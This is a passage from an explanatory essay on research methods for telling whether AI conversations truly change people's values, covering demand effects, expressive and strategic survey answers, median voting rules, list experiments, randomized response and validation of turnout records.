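| Talked with the AI | 0.295 | 0.36 | 0.425 |
| Comparison group | −0.065 | 0 | 0.065 |

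The lower bound is 0.295 − 0.065 = 0.23 SD, and the upper bound is 0.425 + 0.065 = 0.49 SD. Even at the lower bound, the conversation changed the answers. With a distance of 0.6 SD in each group, the same calculation gives a range from −0.24 to 0.96 SD, so the researcher could not tell whether the conversation had raised or lowered support.

Placing the ordinary answers in the middle is a simplifying assumption. If the treated group was already trying to please the researcher as much as it would after a weak push, and the comparison group was doing the same in the opposite direction, a distance of 0.13 gives a range of 0.10 to 0.36. A study that includes the pushed groups measures all four means, so the researcher doesn't have to assume where the ordinary answers fall.

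Few AI persuasion effects are large enough to stay above zero under every version of this calculation. If the distance is 0.13 SD in each group and ordinary answers fall in the middle, the 0.12 SD drop in prejudice after the deep-canvassing conversations could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.25 SD. An ordinary wish to please could therefore have produced the result, though the calculation doesn't show that it did.

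Walter argues that demand is unlikely to explain the Ukraine result because 0.42 SD is more than three times the average of 0.13. This is reasonable but slightly hasty, because demand can distort answers in both groups. In the worst case, we should therefore subtract 0.26, which leaves 0.16. If people are as responsive about Ukraine as they were about returning entrusted money, the worst case falls below zero (0.42 − 0.58).

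All of these calculations take their widths from other tasks. None of those 11 tasks asked for a political opinion or followed a conversation. A researcher writing on a World Bank blog adds that the stakes were trivial (the dictator game split $1) and that participants never met the people running the experiments and had no future dealings with them. Someone who has received life-changing help from a program may have met its staff many times and may think their answers will affect whether the help continues. Ruth's situation is closer to that, since she will sit across a table from the people who read her answers.

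### Using the method with a chatbot

A persuasion study can measure its own widths by adding instructions just before the final question. Half of each group would read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to agree with the policy more than they normally would, and the other half would read "less". A cheaper option is to collect the study's ordinary results first, then ask the same people again with an instruction added. De Quidt and colleagues got very similar widths this way. With opinions, though, some participants might repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would make the widths too small.

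Weak instructions may not be enough here. The bounds enclose the natural answer only if participants learn at least as much about the researcher's wishes from the instruction as they have already learned from the experiment. De Quidt and colleagues think their weak instructions meet this condition in typical experiments, but a conversation that argues one side for several minutes is a much stronger hint than most experiments contain.

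Suppose the conversation leaves a participant 90 percent sure that the researcher hopes for agreement, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then reads an instruction that would, by itself, make her 75 percent sure of the opposite, or odds of 1 to 3. If she treats the two as independent clues, she multiplies the odds and gets 3 to 1, so she is still 75 percent sure that the researcher wants agreement. If she likes to please, her answer is still too favorable, and the supposed lower bound is too high. Only an instruction at least as convincing as the conversation would fix this, but very convincing instructions tend to produce wide bounds.

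Another approach is to give both groups the same instruction, such as telling them that the researchers expect agreement. If everyone believes it, the treated and comparison groups no longer differ in what they think the researchers want, so the difference between their answers is closer to the true effect. This approach works best when both groups respond to the instruction about equally. In the key-pressing task, the estimates that controlled for demand in this way were all within 10 percent of the estimate without that control.

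### Why tests of demand disagree

The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson published a similar test in 2019 and found that telling participants the hypothesis made little difference. De Quidt and colleagues describe an early version that included studies of support for free speech and of partisan news, and an imaginary hiring exercise. In the hiring exercise, some people read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews because of that group's historical advantages. Others read that the researchers expected applicants with African American names to do better because companies want to diversify. Both reasons sound plausible, so participants had no cause to dismiss either, but they responded only modestly to what they read.

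*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence of these effects among 2,254 people, using a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Of the three, the attitude exercise is most like AI persuasion.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), but the effects varied a good deal.

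Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers told people. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, asking participants for a favor instead of stating an expectation made the effect more than four times as large, with similar tasks and participants. An average over many studies is likely to include both kinds of message and so fall somewhere between their effects.

Telling participants the hypothesis adds nothing if they have already worked it out, so an experiment in which everyone was already trying to please the researcher could look exactly like one in which nobody was. This is less of a concern for the three online experiments, because the information did shift participants' beliefs about the hypothesis. Pushing people in both directions is a better check. If participants are already giving the answer they think the researcher wants, an instruction in the opposite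 direction should shift their answers back.

Participants also need a reason and a way to comply. Complying is easy when it only means giving slightly more of a small sum. People may not be willing to misstate a settled opinion on immigration for a stranger's sake, but they have little opinion to misstate when they rate a policy they first heard of ten minutes ago. Demand effects could therefore be larger for obscure issues, on which an AI can also most easily change people's minds. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding pushed groups to a study that covers both obscure and familiar issues.

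### A disguised follow-up

An obfuscated follow-up is a later survey that looks unrelated to the experiment. A participant who does not connect the two has no reason to answer the survey in a way that pleases the experimenter.

Walter ran a disguised follow-up survey, which participants completed an average of 29 days after the Ukraine conversations. It used the same recruitment service, Prolific, but had a different researcher's name, a new layout, header and color scheme, and filler questions around the one about Ukraine. Of the original sample, 70.1 percent took part. The treatment group was still significantly closer to the midpoint than the comparison group. The people who returned had shown almost the same immediate effect as the full sample, so it is unlikely that more persuadable participants were more likely to return.

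This is better evidence against demand effects than the comparison with 0.13 SD, because it comes from the same people answering the same question. But Walter used the original wording, and some participants may have recognized it. Others may have remembered their last answer and repeated it, in which case the disguise would not have corrected an answer they first gave to please.

A smaller effect after a month would also have been hard to interpret, because the persuasion could have worn off or the disguise could have removed the demand. A study could separate these explanations by sending the disguised survey to a random half of participants and, on the same day, a survey openly connected to the experiment to the other half. Time would affect both halves equally, so a larger effect in the open survey would point to demand.

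### Hiding the purpose and asking the wrong question

Many researchers try to keep participants from guessing the study's purpose, as Mathur and colleagues and Teng and colleagues did. De Quidt and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely be sure this has worked. Participants may also act on a mistaken guess about the purpose, and these guesses may differ between the groups. Hiding an AI's aim also changes the treatment, because whether an AI admits that it is trying to persuade affects how people respond to its arguments.

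In a long study, hiding the purpose may be impossible. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some creators posted mainly about politics, while others posted mainly about topics such as food or fashion and only occasionally raised a policy issue. A placebo group was likewise encouraged to follow creators who avoided politics, and another group followed nobody new. To keep people watching, the researchers offered some participants $20 for passing a quiz every two weeks. When later asked what the study was for, 73 percent of respondents named the effect of creators on political attitudes as one of its purposes.

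Around election time, people with the quiz payments who followed either type of progressive-minded creator held policy views 0.11 to 0.15 SD more liberal than the placebo group. Chmel and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that demand effects caused this difference. One is that people who followed the mainly non-political creators did not perceive the content as political, yet their views also moved. People who had not noticed a political message would have had difficulty adjusting their answers to it to please the researchers, although they could still have guessed the topic from the survey questions.

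They also looked at outcomes that a wish to please should have changed even if the creators had no influence. Participants who wanted to look good could have claimed to have voted or joined a protest, but the treated groups did not report more of either. Researchers often call such a measure a placebo outcome. An AI persuasion study could include one by asking about a second issue that participants would expect the researcher to care about but that the chatbot never raised. The issue has to be far from the topic of the conversation, because real persuasion can spread to related beliefs, as it did in the conspiracy experiments.

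If people in the treated groups had given liberal answers to please the researchers, their answers should also have been more liberal than those of the group that followed nobody new. At election time, the differences were only about 0.03 to 0.05 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the contrast with the placebo group arose because the placebo group had become more conservative, which Chmel and colleagues attribute to spending more time on social media. This is evidence against demand effects, but it also makes the creators' own influence on policy answers look smaller.

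### Comparing people who misreport with people who do not

Public records can identify a few of the people who give answers that make them look good. Chmel and colleagues compared what participants said about voting in 2024 with official turnout records, and found that 28 percent had claimed to vote when they had not. If the treatment effects came from people saying what sounded right, they should have been larger among these misreporters. The effects on political positions and participation were nearly identical for misreporters and other participants.

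The comparison is clever and easy to run, but it depends on people who falsely claim to have voted also being the ones who try to please researchers. A person may lie about voting because they would be embarrassed to tell anyone the truth, yet have no interest in helping a researcher confirm a hypothesis about Instagram. A conscientious voter may also be a conscientious participant who wants the study to succeed. Splitting the sample also makes each estimate less precise, so a moderate difference between the groups could go unnoticed.

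A more direct test for AI persuasion would measure participants' wish to please the researchers. Researchers could hint that they want higher or lower answers to an unrelated question, then check whether the AI's effect is larger among participants whose answers shift. Doing this weeks before the conversation with the AI would help hide the study's purpose.

### Pressure from the AI itself

All of these checks concern whether participants are giving the answers they think the researcher wants. In an AI persuasion study, participants may also feel pressure from the AI, which has just spent several minutes arguing for a position. They may give in to end the argument, to avoid seeming stubborn, or because disagreeing with a patient and polite partner feels rude.

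The bounding method does not remove this pressure. Treated participants have the same conversation with the AI whichever way their survey answers are then pushed, so the lower bound still includes whatever the AI's insistence added. A disguised follow-up reduces the pressure more, since the chatbot is gone by then, but it cannot show how much of the immediate effect was compliance.

Whether compliance counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to learn. De Quidt and colleagues note that an experimenter can stand in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that a researcher studying the total response to incentives may want to include people's response to the employer's wishes. Similarly, Ruth's tendency to go along with her assistant belongs in a prediction of what she will enter after a long talk with it, but that tendency is a distortion if the board wants to know whether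 she cares less about animals.

To measure demand effects, researchers have to vary the pressure to agree with the AI while keeping its arguments the same. They could tell some participants that the chatbot will see their final answer and tell others that it will not. They could also have the chatbot end half of its conversations by saying that it is fine to disagree, or have some participants read the same arguments in a text instead of talking to the chatbot.

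A second experiment by Walter comes close to this last design. Participants, about 280 per condition, discussed immigration with an AI, discussed it with a person who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, or read the arguments as a text. Afterwards, their distance from the midpoint of the scale did not differ significantly between conditions, and the change from before was largest for the text. So the change does not seem to have required a persistent conversational partner. But the experiment had no untreated group and excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so regression to the mean could have moved all three averages toward the midpoint. Readers may also have inferred from the text what the researcher wanted.

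### Acts in the same session

Researchers sometimes end a survey by asking participants to donate money or sign a petition, to guard against insincere answers. This asks more of participants than stating an opinion, but they still know who is observing them and may still have a theory about what the researchers want.

The 11 tasks that de Quidt and colleagues used mostly measured behavior, and participants made their choices for real money. The strong instructions still changed behavior in every task, especially in the dictator game, where people were giving money away. In a 2017 version of the paper, they found little evidence that people responded less to demand when their choices had real consequences than when the choices were hypothetical. Small real stakes therefore don't prevent demand effects by themselves.

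Chmel and colleagues included a donation task in their final survey, in January 2025. Participants divided $100 among up to two of ten organizations (four progressive, four conservative and two non-political), knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 randomly selected choices. People who had been offered quiz payments to follow progressive-minded creators favored liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than either comparison group. Chmel and colleagues count this among their evidence against demand effects. But the researchers supplied the money, so participants who wanted to please them could do so at no cost to themselves, in the same survey that asked about their politics.

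Participants would find it harder to adjust their results on other measures in that study to please the researcher. Following the political creators raised the share of correct answers about current events by 19 percentage points around the election, and a participant who wants to please the researcher still has to know which state Tim Walz governs. But this result shows learning, not a change in values. Official turnout records measure behavior outside the survey, and the treatment had no detectable effect on turnout.

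Demand effects are less likely to influence an act when someone other than the researcher records it, at a time separate from the study, and the participant does not connect it with the researcher. Ruth orders for the cooperative through an assistant, and the whole board can read its receipts. Her own grocery receipts from the months before anyone raised the question would be better evidence, because she had no reason then to think the board would see them.

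## Checking survey answers for expressive and strategic responses

People also misstate their values for reasons other than pleasing a researcher. Suppose Ruth has come to care less about farm animals but still ranks animal welfare first. She may be responding expressively, to show which side she is on, because defenders of factory farming annoy her. She may rank it first because she fears the other board members would think less of her if she chose prices, a distortion psychologists call social desirability bias. Or she may be misreporting strategically, because she expects the others to overstate how much prices matter and wants to keep the purchasing plan from favoring low prices too heavily.

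A secret ballot would help if Ruth feared disapproval, but she could still enjoy voting against factory farming or use her vote to influence the plan. A person can also have more than one of these motives at once. *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) describes expressive answers as a way both to raise a person's standing with their political group and to sway others.

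Like demand effects, expressive and strategic responses distort a treatment effect mainly when talking with the AI changes how often people misstate their views, or in which direction.

### Evidence from factual questions

Most research on expressive responding concerns facts, because researchers can tell when a factual answer is wrong. On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary said that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a smaller crowd than at an inauguration of Barack Obama. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed photographs of the two crowds to 1,388 American adults and asked half of them which photo came from which inauguration. Forty-one percent of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8 percent of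 Clinton voters. However, people who had never seen the photos may have guessed in their candidate's favor.

The other half only had to say which photo had more people in it. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters. Ignorance cannot explain that answer, and careless clicking should have been about as common among Clinton voters. So roughly one in eight Trump voters seem to have used the question to show support for him. Schaffner and Luks published these results in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). Ross and Levy repeated the study in 2023 and found the same pattern with a smaller effect.

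Few survey questions have an answer that everyone can see, but researchers can still test for expressive answers by paying people to be accurate. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, did this in national surveys in 2004 and 2008. They asked Americans for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Without payment, 39.6 percent of partisans' answers were errors that flattered their own party and 28.1 percent were errors in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points. In the 2008 survey, a third group received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The bias in that survey was 9.9 points with neither payment nor the appeal, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal, so the appeal worked about as well as money.

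The political scientist John Bullock and colleagues published similar results the same year. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2023) reviews them in detail. In one study, a chance to win a $200 gift certificate for correct answers cut the gap between the parties from 11.8 to 5.3 percent of the scale. In another, paying for correct answers cut it from 14.5 to 5.8 percent, and paying for "don't know" as well cut it to 2.8 percent. Nearly half of the answers in that last group were "don't know", which the researchers counted as neutral.

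Payment can reduce bias in two ways. It can give people who know the answer a reason to stop pretending otherwise. It can also make people who don't know the answer think a little harder, instead of assuming that unemployment must be low because their party is in charge. In the second case, the unpaid answer was a sincere but lazy guess. The many paid "don't know" answers suggest that guessing was common. However, Prior and colleagues found that payment and appeals reduced bias among people who knew more about politics but made no difference among those who knew little. That pattern fits better with people knowingly giving wrong answers.

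### Evidence that most people mean it

In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) ran several experiments meant to discourage expressive answers about two political rumors: among Republicans, that Obama is a Muslim, and among Democrats, that federal officials knew in advance about the September 11 attacks. Berinsky reports null results for all of the experiments, so most people who endorsed the rumors probably believed them.

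Malka and Adelman think researchers and journalists have made too much of expressive responding. The payment studies mostly asked about facts that few people argue over and on which the parties were already close. Payment has less effect on hotly disputed questions. They also doubt that insincere partisans will act on what they privately know. Someone who gives up one convenient claim can adopt another that supports the same party, and their loyalty to that party guides their vote.

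Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether Republicans who said that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election believed it. They surveyed Americans four times between November 2020 and September 2021. In one survey of about 5,000 people, they asked some respondents to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. This request changed Republicans' average belief in the fraud claim by −0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger version, which added that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe, changed it by +0.019. Neither change was statistically significant, and Graham and Yair also found no expressive responding in three other checks.

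Paying for correct answers would not have shown whether people sincerely believed the 2020 election was stolen, because believers would have expected the researchers to disagree and been rewarded for guessing the researchers' opinion. Graham and Yair instead let people bet on whether Trump would be president on a particular date, once in November 2020, when Trump and his allies said they would overturn the result, and once in July 2021, when they predicted his return to office. The bets suggest that about 80 percent of Republicans who made the first prediction were sincere, as were more than 90 percent of those who made the second. But sincere people were not always certain. Those who said fraud had decided the election were about evenly split between people who were confident it had and people who merely found it plausible.

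In more than 40 American studies of this kind, attempts to discourage expressive answers shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about a quarter on average. Results differ a lot between studies, and two recent experiments on economic forecasts disagree. Dolan (2025) describes one of them in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Graham asked over 2,800 people in April and May 2025 to predict growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered some of them $2 for a correct forecast. Republicans were 0.44 SD more optimistic than Democrats without payment and 0.38 SD more optimistic with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

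Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found nearly the opposite. They surveyed about 1,000 people two months before the 2024 election and about 1,000 in March 2025, with some overlap, and asked what inflation would be a year later. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72 to 11.62 percent after the presidency changed hands, while Republicans' fell from 6.02 to −2.12 percent. Paying people up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came, reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70 percent.

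The difference between the two experiments might come from the larger payment or from the topic. Graham's participants gave less stable answers about inflation than about the other statistics, and people with only a vague idea of a number can more easily choose one that suits their party. The type of participant and the political moment are unlikely explanations, because both experiments used participants from Prolific and their 2025 surveys were only weeks apart. Expressive responding usually accounts for a minority of partisan disagreement, and its size varies too much between questions for a researcher studying an AI to apply a correction from someone else's survey.

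### Questions without a correct answer

Researchers cannot check a change in values by paying for accurate answers, because no list of correct values exists. If a researcher offered Ruth $2 for the "right" ranking of her priorities, she could only earn it by guessing which ranking the researcher had in mind. Bets don't help much either. The researcher could pay Ruth for correctly predicting which eggs she will buy next month, but she could earn the money by buying whatever she had predicted.

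Bullock and colleagues suspected that people who misstate facts to favor their party might also misstate their attitudes. Malka and Adelman reply that no convincing evidence supports this for politically salient attitudes. Both could be right, because insincere answers are hard to detect when a question has no correct answer. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak reassurance that people report their attitudes sincerely.

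Honesty requests can also be used with questions about values. A questionnaire can ask people to report what matters to them personally, even if others on their side would answer differently. Such requests cost little and don't hint at a preferred answer, but their record is mixed. An honesty appeal worked very well for Prior and colleagues, while a similar one had no significant effect when Bullock and colleagues tried it.

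Another approach is to let people say what they most want to say before asking the question that matters. Graham and Yair give the example of a restaurant with good food but terrible service. A customer who can only rate the food may mark it down to punish the waiters, but will rate it more fairly after answering a separate question about the service. Similarly, people tend to describe members of the other party as less attractive, but the difference shrinks considerably when they can also rate the person's values. People also tend to call statements they agree with "facts" and statements they dislike "opinions". *Less Partisan but No More Competent* finds that this tendency weakens when people first get to say whether they agree.

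If Ruth is angry that the board spent too much on a new freezer, she may rank low prices first to make a point about waste. The board could ask what she thinks of its spending before asking about her priorities. A study of AI persuasion could likewise let participants say which party they support and what they thought of the chatbot before they rate what matters to them. These extra questions can bring new considerations to mind, so the study should include them for both the AI group and the comparison group but omit them for a random part of each.

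### How an AI could change only what people express

A chatbot can tie a view to a group in passing. It might tell a user that people who care about working families have turned against a policy, or begin a summary with "as a conservative, you probably feel". The user may then answer a survey question about the policy as a member of the group, even if their own view has not changed.

A few words in a question may be enough to prompt expressive answers. For a random half of participants in 2008, Prior and colleagues added a mention of President George W. Bush to the questions about the economy. Partisan bias rose, though the increase was only marginally significant. Appeals and payments for accuracy had about half their usual effect, but the sample was too small to be sure of that reduction. If one mention of a president can lead people to answer a question about gas prices out of party loyalty,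 a ten-minute conversation full of party labels probably can too.

Researchers could test for expressive answers by having a chatbot give everyone the same arguments, but with group labels attached for a random half. Both halves would then answer questions that mention the group and questions that don't. If the labels affect only the answers to questions that mention the group, they have probably changed what people express. If they also affect answers to the other questions, the result is harder to interpret, because people can sincerely adopt the priorities of a group they belong to. Malka and Adelman point out that people can use a view to express an identity and still hold that view.

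A version of the crowd photographs could help here. After a conversation with an AI about farming, participants could look at pictures of two barns that make it obvious which one has more hens per square meter, and say which it is. People whose values alone have changed have no reason to get this wrong. If people who talked with the AI choose the wrong barn more often than people who didn't, and always in favor of the side it argued for, the conversation has made them more inclined to give answers that show support for that side. Their answers about how much they care then deserve less trust too.

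An AI can also make people more honest, which can look like a change in values. Suppose Ruth stopped caring about hens two years ago but was embarrassed to admit it because her fellow board members care about them. After the assistant mentions that many of the cooperative's customers put price first, she enters her true ranking. The conversation would have changed only what she was willing to say. In an experiment, reducing embarrassment in this way would produce a treatment effect on people's answers without changing their values.

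### When answers decide how much each person's values count

Social scientists usually promise participants that their answers will have no consequences for them. An AI that balances several people's values cannot promise this, because it uses the answers to decide what everyone gets. Take just Ruth and Omar, another board member. Each rates from 0 to 100 how strongly the plan should favor animal welfare, and the assistant uses the average. Omar's true rating is 60 and Ruth's is 40, so honest answers give a plan at 50. If Omar reports 80 instead, the average is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60, which is exactly what he wants. With two people, the best report is:

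report = 2 × the plan you want − the other person's report

Ruth can do the same calculation. Her best report against Omar's 80 is 0, which puts the plan at 40. Omar then goes to 100, the top of the scale, and the plan returns to 50. Neither can gain by changing their report again, so the plan stays at 50, as it would be if both had reported honestly. Their reports are now 100 points apart, though their values are still only 20 apart. A researcher who compared their ratings from before and after the assistant arrived might conclude that talking with it had polarized them, when they had only learned how it used their answers.

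Exaggeration has the most effect in small groups. To move the average by 10 points, a member has to overstate by 20 points in a group of two, by 50 in a group of five, and by 1,000 in a group of a hundred, which a 100-point scale does not allow. People may exaggerate even in large groups if they don't know how the system combines their answers, or as a precaution.

A simple check is to ask each member for a second rating that the assistant never receives. If Omar enters 80 for the plan but gives it 60 in a confidential survey, the 20-point difference suggests that he answered the assistant strategically. He has to believe that the survey is separate, so someone outside the board should run it. In an experiment, both groups should have the same stake in their answers and the same knowledge of how the AI uses them. Otherwise the people who talked with the AI may have learned how to get more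 out of it rather than changed their values.

People can also gain from what they say about someone else's values. Suppose Ruth's rating was 60 seven months ago and is now 40, and the board has agreed to ignore any change that the assistant caused. Omar can then report his own 60 honestly and blame the assistant for Ruth's change of mind. If the board believes him, it restores her old rating and the plan moves from 50 to 60. He gains as much as he could have by exaggerating, and a check of his own rating would find nothing false. Ruth has an incentive to say she changed her mind on her own, even if the assistant persuaded her. Either could be telling the truth, but their statements about the cause are weak evidence. The board would do better to decide what counts as proof before it knows whose rating has changed.

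### Median rules and the Bayesian truth serum

The board can remove the reward for exaggeration by using the median, the middle rating when all five are in order. Suppose the true ratings are 20, 35, 40, 60, and 75, with Ruth at 40 and Omar at 60. The average is 46, and Omar can raise it to 54 by reporting 100. The median stays at 40 if he reports 100. He could change it only by reporting less than 40, which would move the plan away from what he wants. If every member likes a plan less the further it is from their own true rating, no member can gain by answering dishonestly.

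This protects the plan better than it protects the measurement. Reporting 100 doesn't help or hurt Omar, so he can still do it for show. He also still has a reason to blame the assistant, because getting Ruth's old rating restored would make the five ratings 20, 35, 60, 60 and 75, raising the median from 40 to 60. An AI trying to shift the plan would likewise need to influence only the member with the middle rating.

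Median rules have other limits. With only two people there is no middle rating, but adding a fixed third number, such as 50, solves that. When the assistant has to divide 100 points among several goals, the medians for the separate goals may not add up to 100, and rescaling them can let members gain by exaggerating again. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly members at the ends of the scale feel, which some boards would consider unfair.

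Drazen Prelec, a behavioral scientist at MIT, proposed a different remedy in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. In the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. They earn a score:

score = log(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + a reward for accurate predictions

Suppose a thousand members of a cooperative choose between "animals first" and "prices first". The geometric mean of their predictions for the share choosing animals is 20 percent, and the actual share is 30 percent. Everyone who chose animals scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, for that answer. If the geometric mean of the predictions for prices was 80 percent, those who chose prices score log(70/80), or about −0.13.

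The score rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Those who put animals first expect more people to share their view than the rest of the group predicts. Their real view therefore seems to them the answer most likely to be more common than predicted, so they expect to score best by giving it.

That reasoning holds only if there are many respondents who draw similar conclusions from similar views and expect the others to be honest. Five board members are far too few. The payment also has to outweigh whatever people gain by lying, and Omar may care more about the plan than about a few dollars. Even when it works, the truth serum rewards people for reporting the values they have now, so it cannot show whether an AI gave them those values. If an AI tells some members that nearly everyone puts prices first, their predictions and the scores change,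 even though their values may not.

### Lists and dice

When people fear disapproval, a researcher can arrange the question so that nobody learns what any one person answered. In a list experiment, participants say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. A random half sees a short list, such as "I cook most days", "I often eat out" and "I own a bicycle". The other half sees the same list plus the sensitive statement, for instance "I don't mind if hens live in cages". Then:

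share who hold the view = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

If people who see the extra statement count 1.9 true statements on average and the others count 1.5, about 40 percent of people hold the view. This estimate is accurate only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others and if they count honestly. A person's total reveals their answer to every statement if all or none are true for them, so researchers try to include statements that rarely go together, such as cooking most days and often eating out.

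To find out whether an AI changed the share, researchers need both lists in both groups:

effect = (long − short, among people who talked with the AI) − (long − short, in the comparison group)

Each of those four averages contains random error, and the errors add up. With 8,000 participants, each average comes from 2,000 people. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the effect, its typical error from chance, is √(4 × 1 / 2,000) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. A direct yes-or-no question needs only two averages, from 4,000 people each. When about half say yes, the variance is 0.25 and the standard error is √(2 × 0.25 / 4,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points. The list's standard error is four times as large, and because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the list needs 16 times as many participants, or 128,000, to be as precise as the direct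 question.

With 8,000 respondents, the list version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 12.5 points, while the direct question would have the same chance of detecting one of about 3 points. A researcher who finds an effect on the direct question but none on the list can't conclude from this that people were misstating their views, because the list may have been too noisy to detect the effect.

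Randomized response hides answers at a lower cost. In one version, each participant rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it shows one, says "no" if it shows six, and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the person or the die, but the researcher knows the odds:

share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

true share = (share saying yes − 1/6) × 1.5

If 40 percent say yes, the true share is about 35 percent. Multiplying by 1.5 also multiplies the standard error by 1.5.

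| Method | Standard error of the AI's effect with 8,000 people | Sample needed to match a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, about half saying yes | 1.1 points | 8,000 |
| Randomized response with a die | 1.7 points | 18,000 |
| List experiment, count SD of 1 | 4.5 points | 128,000 |

The die method is much cheaper than the list method, but some people refuse to say "yes" to an embarrassing statement just because they rolled a one, and others suspect a trick. The list method is easier to explain and doesn't ask anyone to say something false.

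Both methods work by hiding who gave which answer, so they do little about expressive or strategic answers. Someone who doesn't mind cages but wants to express opposition to factory farming, or to lower the published total, can leave the statement about cages out of their count or say "no" whatever the die shows. The list experiment by Graham and Yair found no expressive responding, but that could mean either that people were sincere or that they enjoyed taking a side even when nobody could see it.

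The cooperative's assistant could not use such answers in any case, because it needs a rating from each member to draw up the plan and these methods produce only a group average. A large cooperative could at most use one of them to check whether its members' ordinary answers are too flattering. To learn more about Ruth, the board would have to look at what she does when acting on her values means giving something up.

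## Choosing an action to observe: voting, donating and buying

Ruth votes, gives to charity and buys food, and any of these acts might reflect a change in how much she cares about animals. They differ in how easily others can observe them, how much time or money they take, and how many other reasons she could have for them. A researcher studying an AI's effect on people's values has to choose which of these acts to observe, preferably before the study begins, because someone who chooses afterwards can usually find one that fits the expected result.

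### What makes an act good evidence

An act is better evidence about values when it has real stakes. If Ruth pays 60 cents more for free-range eggs, she gives up something else the money could buy, and how much she is willing to give up is close to what we mean by how much she cares. The researcher should also observe the act through a receipt, bank record or official register rather than ask Ruth about it.

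Privacy matters because people adjust their actions, as well as their answers, for an audience. A researcher can still observe a private action if a record of it would exist anyway. A supermarket keeps Ruth's receipts whether or not anyone is studying her, and a researcher can ask for them later with her permission.

Researchers should observe an act that the AI did not ask for. If a chatbot urges Ruth to order a vegetarian meal kit and she does, her values may have changed, or she may only have complied or learned that the kit existed. If she starts choosing different eggs, which the chatbot never mentioned, compliance is a less likely explanation.

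A single act depends heavily on chance, such as what the shop had in stock, so the act should also be one that people repeat. Psychologists use a standard formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, for how much repetition helps:

reliability of a total over k acts = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r, the correlation between one act and another of the same kind, is only 0.1 for food purchases, a total over 20 purchases has a reliability of 2 / 2.9, or about 0.69, so it should correlate at about 0.69 with a total over another 20. A voter in a country that holds a national election every two years takes about 40 years to cast 20 votes.

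Finally, the act should depend on one value more than on others. Someone may buy less beef to spare animals, limit climate change, protect their heart or save money. A donation to a farm animal sanctuary has fewer possible motives.

### Voting: turnout is on record

Many US states make public who voted, but never whom they voted for. Researchers can therefore validate turnout by looking up each survey respondent in the official files.

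The survey answers need this check. In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) use a turnout figure of 58.8 percent of eligible Americans for the 2016 presidential election, but 76.0 and 83.8 percent of respondents in two large academic surveys said they had voted. They matched both surveys to a file of more than 180 million registered voters and found that 30 to 40 percent of the nonvoters they could match had claimed to have voted. Educated people and those interested in politics were more likely to make this false claim. The problem also exists outside the United States. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites a review of 130 studies in 43 countries, with an average gap of 13 percent between reported and official turnout.

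False claims of voting explain only part of the gap. Jackman and Spahn (2019), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, examined a 2012 survey whose face-to-face interviews overestimated turnout by at least 13 points. They attribute about six points to false claims, four to nonvoters being less likely to take part, and three to the survey prompting some people to vote.

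People seem to misreport voting in particular. *Validation*, a study that compared survey answers with public records, found that respondents regularly misreported whether they had voted but almost never misreported their race, their party or whether they had voted by mail. When Hanmer, Banks and White told some respondents that researchers would check their answers against public records, those respondents overreported voting less. Many people who falsely claim to have voted therefore probably know they didn't.

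Public records contain errors too. *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* questions whether validated turnout is more accurate than self-reports, and critics of validation point to mistakes in matching people to files. Pew Research Center cites an estimate that commercial voter files omit at least 11 percent of adults. In an experiment, however, these errors should be about equally common in both groups, so they make an effect look smaller but are unlikely to create one.

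False claims are more troublesome because an AI can change how common they are. If a share m of nonvoters claim to have voted, then:

reported turnout = true turnout + m × (1 − true turnout)

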